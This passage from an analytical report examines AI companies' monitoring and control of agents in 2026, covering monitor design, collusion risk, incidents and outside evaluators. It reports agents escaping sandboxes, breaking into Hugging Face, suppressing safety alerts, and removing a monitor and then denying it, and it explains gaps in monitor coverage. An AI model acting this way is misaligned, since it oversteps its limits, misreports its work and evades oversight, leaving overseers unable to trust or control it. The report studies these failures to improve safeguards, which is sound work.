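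| Google DeepMind | 3 (prototype), or 4 (in production) on an executive's word | Results from a million tasks; an interview | It is unclear how much of the agents' work the production systems cover |
| Anthropic | 4 (in production) | Its own risk reports and its filing for investors | Acknowledged gaps in coverage |
| Meta, xAI | Not rated | Too little to go on | Silence is not evidence that they have no monitoring |

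OpenAI qualifies for level 5 because even the lowest outside estimate, 75 per cent, is most of the traffic. Level 8 would require evidence from real incidents that its monitoring has prevented harm.

### A strong watcher instead of a trusted one

OpenAI has adopted monitoring by AI, but it chose GPT-5.4 Thinking as its main monitor because the model was powerful, whereas trusted monitoring calls for a weaker, trusted model. In October the company reported that monitors based on Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. It acknowledged that part of the difference arose because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol, and Diario TI notes that it did not publish the detection rates.

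A strong monitor is a sensible choice for the misbehaviour OpenAI has found so far. When an agent breaks rules because it is too eager to finish a task, the monitor is not colluding with it, so a more capable monitor will catch more. But if the agent is scheming, a monitor built from the same model or a closely related one may be scheming too, and may not report the misbehaviour.

The risk of collusion can change which monitor is better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a frontier monitor catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour if it is honest and none if it is colluding with the agent, while a weaker, trusted monitor always catches 50 per cent. Against an overeager agent, the frontier monitor is better. But if the agent is scheming, and this makes collusion 70 per cent likely, the frontier monitor catches only 24 per cent on average (0.3 × 0.8). At these detection rates, the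 frontier monitor is better only if the chance of collusion is below 37.5 per cent.

A company could run both and investigate anything either flags. OpenAI may be doing something like this, since one of its researchers said in March that several monitors, including older models, checked every session. But an older model counts as trusted only if there is good reason to think it isn't scheming, and age alone doesn't establish that. GPT-4o's role in the 2025 study was closer to trusted monitoring, because it was weaker than the model it watched, but that was an experiment, not the system OpenAI later used for its coding agents.

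The activation probes do not solve the problem either. They are simple classifiers, far too limited to scheme, but they are not a weaker model checking a stronger one's work, and internal Codex traffic bypasses them anyway.

OpenAI's arrangement more closely resembles untrusted monitoring. Control researchers who propose untrusted monitoring also look for ways to detect or prevent collusion between the monitor and the model it watches. Without such precautions, a company is assuming that its monitor is honest. The OpenAI researcher agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but there is no clear public evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem or that any company was running the complete protocol.

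In Astra's system card, OpenAI called alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and valued monitoring mainly for the visibility it provides. In August it said it expected AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. That plan works if alignment has mostly succeeded, but control researchers want safeguards that would work even if alignment had failed.

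There is also no clear public evidence that companies use resampling, the third protocol. The published descriptions of OpenAI's October system cover reviewing, investigating, alerting and pausing, but not asking a model for the same step again. OpenAI may use resampling without having disclosed it. Companies have some reason not to disclose particular safeguards, because later models may learn about them from public documents.

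Resampling would also fit poorly into a system that mostly reviews work after the fact, because it requires the company to decide before the agent acts. OpenAI said in March that faster reviews might eventually let it check actions in advance. The pauses it has added since then can stop an agent from continuing, but they usually come after the action that triggered them.

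## What did the incidents of 2026 show about these safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic had several accidents with their agents in 2026, and each tested the company's safeguards. A company may have a monitor but not run it on the work where the trouble starts. A monitor that is running may miss the misbehaviour, or staff may decide to carry on after it raises an alert.

### A pause during internal use

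The first case to become public went fairly well. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model began doing things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's workplace chat service. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this one spent an hour getting out and posted the results on a public website.

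OpenAI said that limited, monitored use had revealed these problems, but it did not say whether an automated alert or an employee caught the first one. It turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions, and then restored limited access.

There was monitoring, and people acted on what they learned, but only after the event. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was only a better way to train a small language model, but withdrawing the post would have been just as useless if the model had published something dangerous.

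OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. That attempt also failed, but a security team worried about insider threats would probably want to know about it.

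### The warnings before Hugging Face

On the day that account came out, OpenAI's staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for the answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the company's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations.

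OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off because a company can't measure the most a model can do while filters stop it from trying. But a monitor that only reads transcripts does not change the model's score, so OpenAI did not need to leave it off for the test.

Ordinary security tools did raise alarms. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out the sequence:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
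- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the flaw they had found, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
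- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it.
- **19 July:** a third alert finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluations.

More than six weeks passed between the first observation and the breach. Each group of staff seems to have dealt with its immediate problem, such as an odd agent, a noisy test or a broken server. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen agents using it in May and responders had found it in June. Fixing the server was sensible, but somebody also needed to ask why agents taking a test had sought control of it.

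The third alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, not their actions against Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, the same kind of tool that had detected their activity.

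OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, it wrote "should have", which fits the record better. Nearly everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis of the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed, so it leaves out all the earlier warnings.

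### Replaying the breach

OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service.

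A thirty-hour margin would have left staff about a day to spare even if they had taken five and a half hours to respond, as they did on 19 July. The result therefore supports the view that extending an existing kind of monitor to more of the company's work could have prevented the breach.

The replay is still OpenAI's own reconstruction. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation, and none has emerged elsewhere. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, but those tests did not check the replay.

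The replay may also have been too easy a test. While investigating the breach, OpenAI tuned its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it. If the current system includes any of that tuning, the replay partly tested the monitor on behaviour it had been tuned to catch. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had never seen. It would also count false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alert about everything would have passed this replay.

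The margin also depends on which event counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, about three days before they first got data out of Hugging Face's systems. The replay probably measures from a later step. If so, a monitor might have had an even earlier chance to raise the alarm.

A replay cannot test how staff respond to an alert. In June the staff on call had an alert about agents in the same evaluation, knew what was causing it, and let the run continue. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if they had made a different decision than in June. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, which makes pausing the default for critical alerts, is aimed at this failure. It may be as important as the better monitor for preventing a repeat.

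### Incidents nobody noticed at the time

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the first three break-ins by its models. It disclosed them on 30 July. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, including three incidents in which they attacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed until it searched its records.

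Anthropic had evidently kept enough records to reconstruct what happened, but no alert led anyone to check them in time. Reading a sample by hand would probably not have helped. If each incident was a single run, only three of the 141,006 runs were involved, and staff who read a random 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of the three. Finding events this rare requires automated review of nearly every run.

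The faulty set-up should have been much easier to find. Checking whether the test environment could reach the internet would have exposed the problem before any model attacked anyone, and would not have required an AI monitor. This check is an ordinary engineering precaution, and the argument about scheming doesn't strengthen the case for it.

Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not confined to two companies. Companies are not always the first to report such cases. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The known incidents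 are therefore a poor guide to how often such incidents occur.

### Fifteen minutes, then two and a half hours

The incident on 20 September tested the expanded system on real work. An OpenAI agent was being trained on a search task in an environment that should have had no access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

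This is by far the best public evidence that monitoring works at an AI company. In July, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after the victim announced it, but in September it learned of the incident while the run was still going. OpenAI's safety case for the training had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet, but was right that monitoring would detect it if it did.

The safeguards worked less well at stopping the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and that its failure to do so caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

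The delay did little harm, since the agent was only asking a chatbot for help. But a company has to count the whole time from when an agent misbehaves to when it is stopped, which here was closer to three hours than to 15 minutes.

OpenAI responded more firmly afterwards. It abandoned training of that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. The Tribune reports that it also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. By then staff were clearly taking the alert seriously, even though doing so set back the company's research.

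### Agents that weakened the monitoring

On 3 October, two days after training resumed, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed safety alerts to OpenAI's security team. It was doing routine engineering for a researcher, who had told it not to post anything in Slack during a search, and it treated that instruction as covering safety notifications too. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor from software it was adapting, then denied having done so when the user asked.

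Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguard. In the first case, a subagent had initially warned against silencing the alerts. In the second, another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor.

The Sol case shows a weakness in coverage figures. The monitor kept recording its findings after the agent had cut off the alerts, so the session could truthfully have been counted as monitored even though nobody would have received a warning about it. A company that reports coverage should therefore count only activity from which an alert can still reach a person.

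OpenAI also disclosed several cases in which agents had launched new workloads with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring the agents, but not the workloads they had launched. Monitoring everything that employees launch is no longer enough once agents can launch workloads too. The agents do not appear to have been trying to escape supervision, but a scheming model could use the same gap to run a hidden copy of itself.

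Neither of the two October cases received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. The lower ratings may be justified because the practical harm was small. But an agent that removes a monitor and then denies doing so makes every later safeguard less reliable, and a severity scale based mainly on immediate damage will underrate such cases.

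OpenAI has since updated Auto-Review, a model that checks some of its agents' actions before they take effect. The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, and now has specific instructions about misalignment monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. If it does, an agent could no longer leave a new workload unmonitored by default.

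### Overeager or scheming?

OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to agents trying too hard to complete a task, and the Hugging Face evidence supports that explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. If the agents had been seeking power for its own sake, there is no obvious reason why they would have waited until they were stuck.

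The agents also wrote openly in their chain of thought about their attempts to trick the test's automated grader, which a careful schemer would have kept hidden. Unclear instructions may also have contributed in some cases. UK AISI saw Sol take unsanctioned actions during a separate set of security tests, and OpenAI reports that the agents had received no explicit rules on how they could use the internet.

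Overeager agents did several things that control researchers had expected mainly of schemers. Agents on separate tasks pooled what they found. Some set aside their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group, and some carried on after noting that their actions were probably unauthorised. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident, and Mallen had warned that motives might spread in a similar way. The agents also helped each other, perhaps because shared discoveries made everyone's task easier, although Mallen had thought that one fitness seeker would have little reason to help another.

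Some agents refused to take part, however, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Control researchers' usual assumption that every copy will follow a single plan was too pessimistic for these models. But agents still cooperated well enough to break into another company, so assuming no coordination would have been a much worse mistake.

The October cases are harder to explain as eagerness, because removing a monitor doesn't obviously help with a coding task. OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring and look for excuses to do so. OpenAI admits it does not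 yet have a satisfying explanation.

A comparison could help to separate carelessness from a tendency to remove monitors. Suppose OpenAI gave agents many similar coding jobs, each with one inconvenient component that they had to keep. If agents dropped the component 6 per cent of the time when it was a monitor and 5 per cent when it was something else, carelessness would be a good explanation. If the figures were 6 and 1 per cent, the agents would seem to be singling out monitors. OpenAI plans to run paired tests and to resample how agents continue from the same point, using resampling for research rather than as a safeguard.

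The incidents are so far only weak evidence that companies should expect scheming, but they make the dispute less important to some decisions. Even sceptics now have a practical reason to protect monitors from the agents they watch and to plan for agents that cooperate. The dispute still matters for judging the monitors, because a schemer would try to hide from them, and the agents they did well against in September and in the replay made little effort to do so.

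### Technique, coverage and organisation

In a failure of technique, a safeguard was in use but did not work. In a failure of coverage, the safeguard was not applied to the work in question. In a failure of organisation, people had the information or authority to act but did not use it well.

| Incident | Technique | Coverage | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | The sandbox failed, and checks on single actions missed harmful sequences | None evident | None evident |
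| Hugging Face | The sandbox failed | Misalignment monitors were not running | Staff let a run continue after an alert, and early warnings did not reach the right people |
| Anthropic's tests | None evident | No review caught the attacks in time | Nobody noticed that the tests had internet access |
| 20 September | Isolation and the automatic stop both failed | None evident | Staff were unsure whether to stop the run |
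| October | Safeguards did not prevent agents from weakening the monitoring | Some work that agents launched was unmonitored | Severity ratings did not trigger an immediate page |

The techniques that failed were mostly for containing or stopping agents. Monitoring for misalignment worked in the one case where it clearly ran and had a live connection to staff, but one success is weak evidence. The table probably understates how often monitors fail, because it may miss cases where a monitor wrongly cleared a transcript and nobody noticed. If a company forgot to switch a monitor on, somebody can find that out afterwards from its records.

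Even so, the most damaging failures were of coverage and organisation. OpenAI already had the monitors but did not run them on the evaluations, and it had received several warnings from people and ordinary security tools. Running the monitors there, or stopping the run in June, might well have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That supports Shlegeris's view that getting companies to use safety measures was a bigger obstacle than inventing them.

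## What have government institutes and outside evaluators added?

Outsiders can check what an AI company claims about its monitoring only if the company gives them access, and since 2025 a few have received it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. METR has tested monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began hosting evaluators in their offices for longer stays.

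### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI funds control research through grants and has had its own control team since at least the spring of 2025. The grants come from a general fund, so they don't show how much the government spends on control.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that UK AISI has also worked with Google DeepMind's safety team on some of the practical difficulties of control monitoring in deployed systems. A company has to consider the cost of reading millions of sessions and the patience of the staff who answer the alerts, both of which researchers can ignore in an experiment.

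Their team also worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into agents the company already used internally. This strengthens the evidence that Google DeepMind runs monitoring in production, which previously came only from an interview with one executive. But the new evidence is still the company's own account, and it includes no figure for coverage.

AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* reports that the institute found weaknesses in internal monitors at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic and is helping the companies improve them. This shows that a monitor can fail, but not how often it would fail in use, because testers who search for weeks may find faults that a real agent would never come across.

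### Shared tests

A shared evaluation environment is a ready-made test that different organisations can run. It includes tasks, the simulated computer systems where an agent does them, and rules for scoring the agent and the monitor.

Companies' results are hard to compare without a shared test. Suppose one company says its monitor catches 90 per cent of staged sabotage and another says 60 per cent. The first may have staged cruder sabotage. If both run the same test and score 55 and 70 per cent, the second monitor is better on that test, provided the two raise false alarms about equally often. A shared test also lets an outsider with access to the monitor repeat the measurement instead of relying on the company's report.

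According to *ControlConf 2026*, both Anthropic and Meta have included sabotage evaluations in recent system cards. These evaluations, such as Anthropic's for Opus 4, test whether an agent can complete a hidden harmful task without the monitor flagging it. Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI is releasing tests that other developers could run on their own models to measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

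Meta's tests are welcome evidence from a company that has published little about its safeguards. But a sabotage evaluation measures whether a model can get past the monitor used in the test, so it shows little about how well Meta monitors its own agents unless Meta uses a similar monitor on them.

A shared test may also be a poor fit for a particular company. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered running Anthropic's monitors on MALT, its own collection of recorded agent behaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR decided against it because the recorded behaviour did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect.

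### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed the pilot risk report from August to October 2025. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR replied with a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. One assumption was that the model had never been penalised in training for writing misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.

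Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's question led the company to correct its understanding of its own model on a point important to anyone who relies on reading that model's reasoning.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant and a few of them new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have learned to do simple misaligned reasoning and recognise tests without showing either in its chain of thought. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. That difficulty probably depends on the precautions in place.

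METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. That reasoning gives little reason to expect the risk from more capable models to be low.

METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were true. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted the company's answers, one interview with a randomly chosen member of that staff would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews would have a 65 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

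METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies periodically, rather than one model at a time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach, which began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. xAI did not take part. During the same period, METR's David Rein spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found faults.

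Assessing a whole company makes sense given what went wrong in 2026, because a review of one model or one monitor might miss that some agents have no monitor. OpenAI took part in the exercise that ended in March, but in July its agents broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation that had no misalignment monitoring. A company can change what it runs within weeks, so occasional reviews will miss some problems.

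Outside evaluators also rely on evidence from a company's own monitors. In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI had shared relevant incidents found by its internal monitoring. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection. This is another reason to be cautious about the fall in serious flags from Sol to Astra.

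### Three weeks at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, the day after OpenAI found evidence of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research began a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. The review was separate from their investigation of the breach. Each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff until 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

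The outside researchers found faults in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the only public evidence for them is OpenAI's own statement.

The findings were also out of date when they appeared. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers were there. METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after finishing the review.

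### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, with the Hugging Face breach still in the news, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had started with METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes more restrictive terms for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is doing a narrower review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

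OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the safeguards on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including cases that the company's monitors may have missed.
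- Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's part could supply some of the missing evidence on recall. Suppose METR searched the training records without looking at the monitor's alerts and found 50 cases of misbehaviour, 40 of which the monitor had also flagged. The estimated recall would be about 80 per cent. True recall could be lower, since METR and the monitor might both miss the subtlest cases, but the estimate would be based on real misbehaviour rather than a red team's imitation. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of the monitoring system, which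 could show whether the summer's fixes work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of what Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

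OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The list is still a serious restriction. The warnings before the Hugging Face breach were scattered among several groups of staff, so an evaluator would have needed to know much of the story already to know whom to ask for. Slack would have been one of the better places to learn about those warnings.

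### Who pays, and who may redact

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. But it is paying Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to avoid offending a partner.

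METR took no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic expects some other nonprofits to fund their own assessments. UK AISI is publicly funded. Not being paid by the company removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

Companies have a reasonable worry about trade secrets. The details of how a company trained a model may help an evaluator judge its risks and help a rival copy it. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The terms they settled on differ a good deal:

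| Review | What the company could do | What the evaluators could tell the public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Redact its own report and check METR's text for confidential material | Whether the redactions were justified | METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redact sensitive information | A broad summary, but not what OpenAI had redacted | The Straits Times |
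| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, with no veto over findings | Their findings, and any objection to the redactions | NDTV |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect their conclusions | Mowshowitz |

The summer pilot had the weakest terms for public disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and readers of the summary could not tell whether it left out something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future. Secrecy can also keep findings from an evaluator's own staff. After the test of Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version (METR, 2026).

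Apollo's terms are better, though it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Tanya Verma of Tinfoil has proposed a technical way to reduce the conflict over secrets. An outsider's auditing software would run in secure hardware alongside an AI company's models and check their activity without revealing it. The AI company would still have to agree to install the software.

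Courts depend less on a company's goodwill than evaluators do, because they can order it to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal records that OpenAI's evaluators could not have published.

### Testing what companies had built

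Outside bodies have mostly checked monitors that companies had already built. OpenAI had been monitoring its coding agents for about nine months when METR and Redwood began checking its work, and Google DeepMind built its monitors with Google's own security teams. If control research reached these companies, it more likely did so through their own staff than through outside evaluators. Anthropic had a control team by early 2025. Shah and Farquhar write that Google DeepMind made experiments on monitoring a priority a couple of years before their July 2026 summary, because it seemed plausible that the company would soon need monitoring.

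Control researchers did contribute a way of testing. Redwood attacked experimental safeguards in 2023, and by 2026, less than three years later, UK AISI and METR were using much the same method on monitors that companies relied on. One of the two researchers at OpenAI came from Redwood.

The known results of this testing are mostly repairs and corrections. There is no clear public evidence that an outside evaluator persuaded a company to start monitoring its agents. OpenAI's largest expansions of monitoring coverage came after the Hugging Face breach.

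Evaluators may prove more useful for keeping safeguards in place. A company that expects METR to examine its records every few months has a reason to maintain coverage after people have forgotten the last incident, as long as METR is free to publish what it finds.

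## How much of this is owed to control research, and how much to ordinary security?

The staff who started monitoring agents inside AI companies could have taken the idea from control research or from ordinary security. Control researchers had proposed AI monitors since 2023, but security specialists had been restricting and watching insiders for decades before that. A competent security team could have recommended most of what the companies now do. Control research is the more likely source of a smaller set of practices, mostly tests of whether a model could get past its monitor.

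### Security before AI control

Five older security practices closely resemble the safeguards that AI companies now use on agents. NIST, the US government's standards body, put several of these practices in its main catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, in 2005.

| Practice | Early statement | Official standard | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: running a program where it cannot reach other systems or leak data | Butler Lampson, 1973 | NIST 800-53, 2005 | Sandboxes |
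| Least privilege: giving each user and program only the access its job needs | Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975 | NIST 800-53, 2005 | Limits on what an agent can open or change |
| Logging: recording activity and searching the records for misuse | James Anderson, 1980 | US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", 1985 | Monitors that read agents' transcripts |
| Separation of duties: requiring two people for a sensitive step | David Clark and David Wilson, 1987, borrowing from accounting | NIST 800-53, 2005 | A second model that reviews an agent's action |
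| Insider-threat programmes: looking for staff who misuse legitimate access | Executive Order 13587, 2011 | National minimum standards, 2012 | Treating agents as possible insiders |

President Obama issued the executive order after an army analyst passed hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. It required the agencies that handled such documents to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Under the minimum standards of 2012, they had to monitor what their employees did on classified networks. Much the same measures are still standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists least privilege, monitoring and access certification (regular checks that people still need the permissions they have) among the main controls against insiders.

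Security engineers also had requirements for a good guard. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, Anderson set three for the mechanism that checks each attempt to use a protected resource. Nobody should be able to tamper with it, it should check every attempt, and it should be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. OpenAI failed to meet the first requirement in October 2026, when an agent removed a monitor. Coverage figures measure how close a company comes to meeting the second. A large language model cannot meet the third. An engineer trained on Anderson's rules would therefore have approved of OpenAI's effort to monitor everything, but might have objected to its using one of its most capable models as the guard.

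### What Google DeepMind took from each field

Google DeepMind has been unusually open about where its plans came from. Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety and alignment team, and the security executive Four Flynn announced its AI Control Roadmap in a blog post, *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). They thank seventeen people, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The acknowledgement shows that the company was in direct contact with the founders of the field, though what the two contributed could have been anything from the central idea to comments on a late draft.

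The content shows control researchers' influence too. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) assumes a hypothetical AI adversary that pursues undesirable goals during internal deployment, as control researchers do in their experiments. One of its fifteen proposed measures, according to Kahn, is to have a less sophisticated but trusted model read an agent's reasoning. Control researchers call this trusted monitoring, and a security team is unlikely to have come up with both the same design and the word "trusted" by chance.

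Google DeepMind drew just as clearly on ordinary security. "We borrow a lot from security," Shah told Kahn, though he added that AI differs systematically from humans. The company based its list of possible attacks on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' methods that the American nonprofit MITRE has published since 2015. It called its own version TRAIT&R, for Taxonomy of Rogue AI Tactics and Routines. Even the assumption of an adversary inside the company may not have come from Redwood, since Phuong and colleagues say cybersecurity inspired their worst-case approach. Shlegeris had defended the same approach by comparing it with a principle from cryptography. Google DeepMind could have taken the approach from security directly or through control research, and its document would look the same either way.

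The two contributions are easier to separate in the taxonomy. MITRE's catalogue lists what attackers have been seen to do, whereas TRAIT&R covers what a hypothetical AI might do. TRAIT&R takes its format from security, but some of its entries had to come from elsewhere, such as sabotage by persuasion, in which an agent presents flawed results and hides the flaws until its users reach a wrong conclusion. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, notes that MITRE's catalogue has no place for an authorised system that goes beyond what its operators intended, and no equivalent of "capability concealment", where a system hides what it can do. Control researchers had worried about such concealment since they first asked whether a model might deliberately fail a test.

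Shah and Flynn describe control as an extra layer on top of both alignment and a security foundation of sandboxing, protection for individual devices and resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in text the agent will read). So by the company's own account, some of the security around its agents is not part of control.

### Do agents need new principles?

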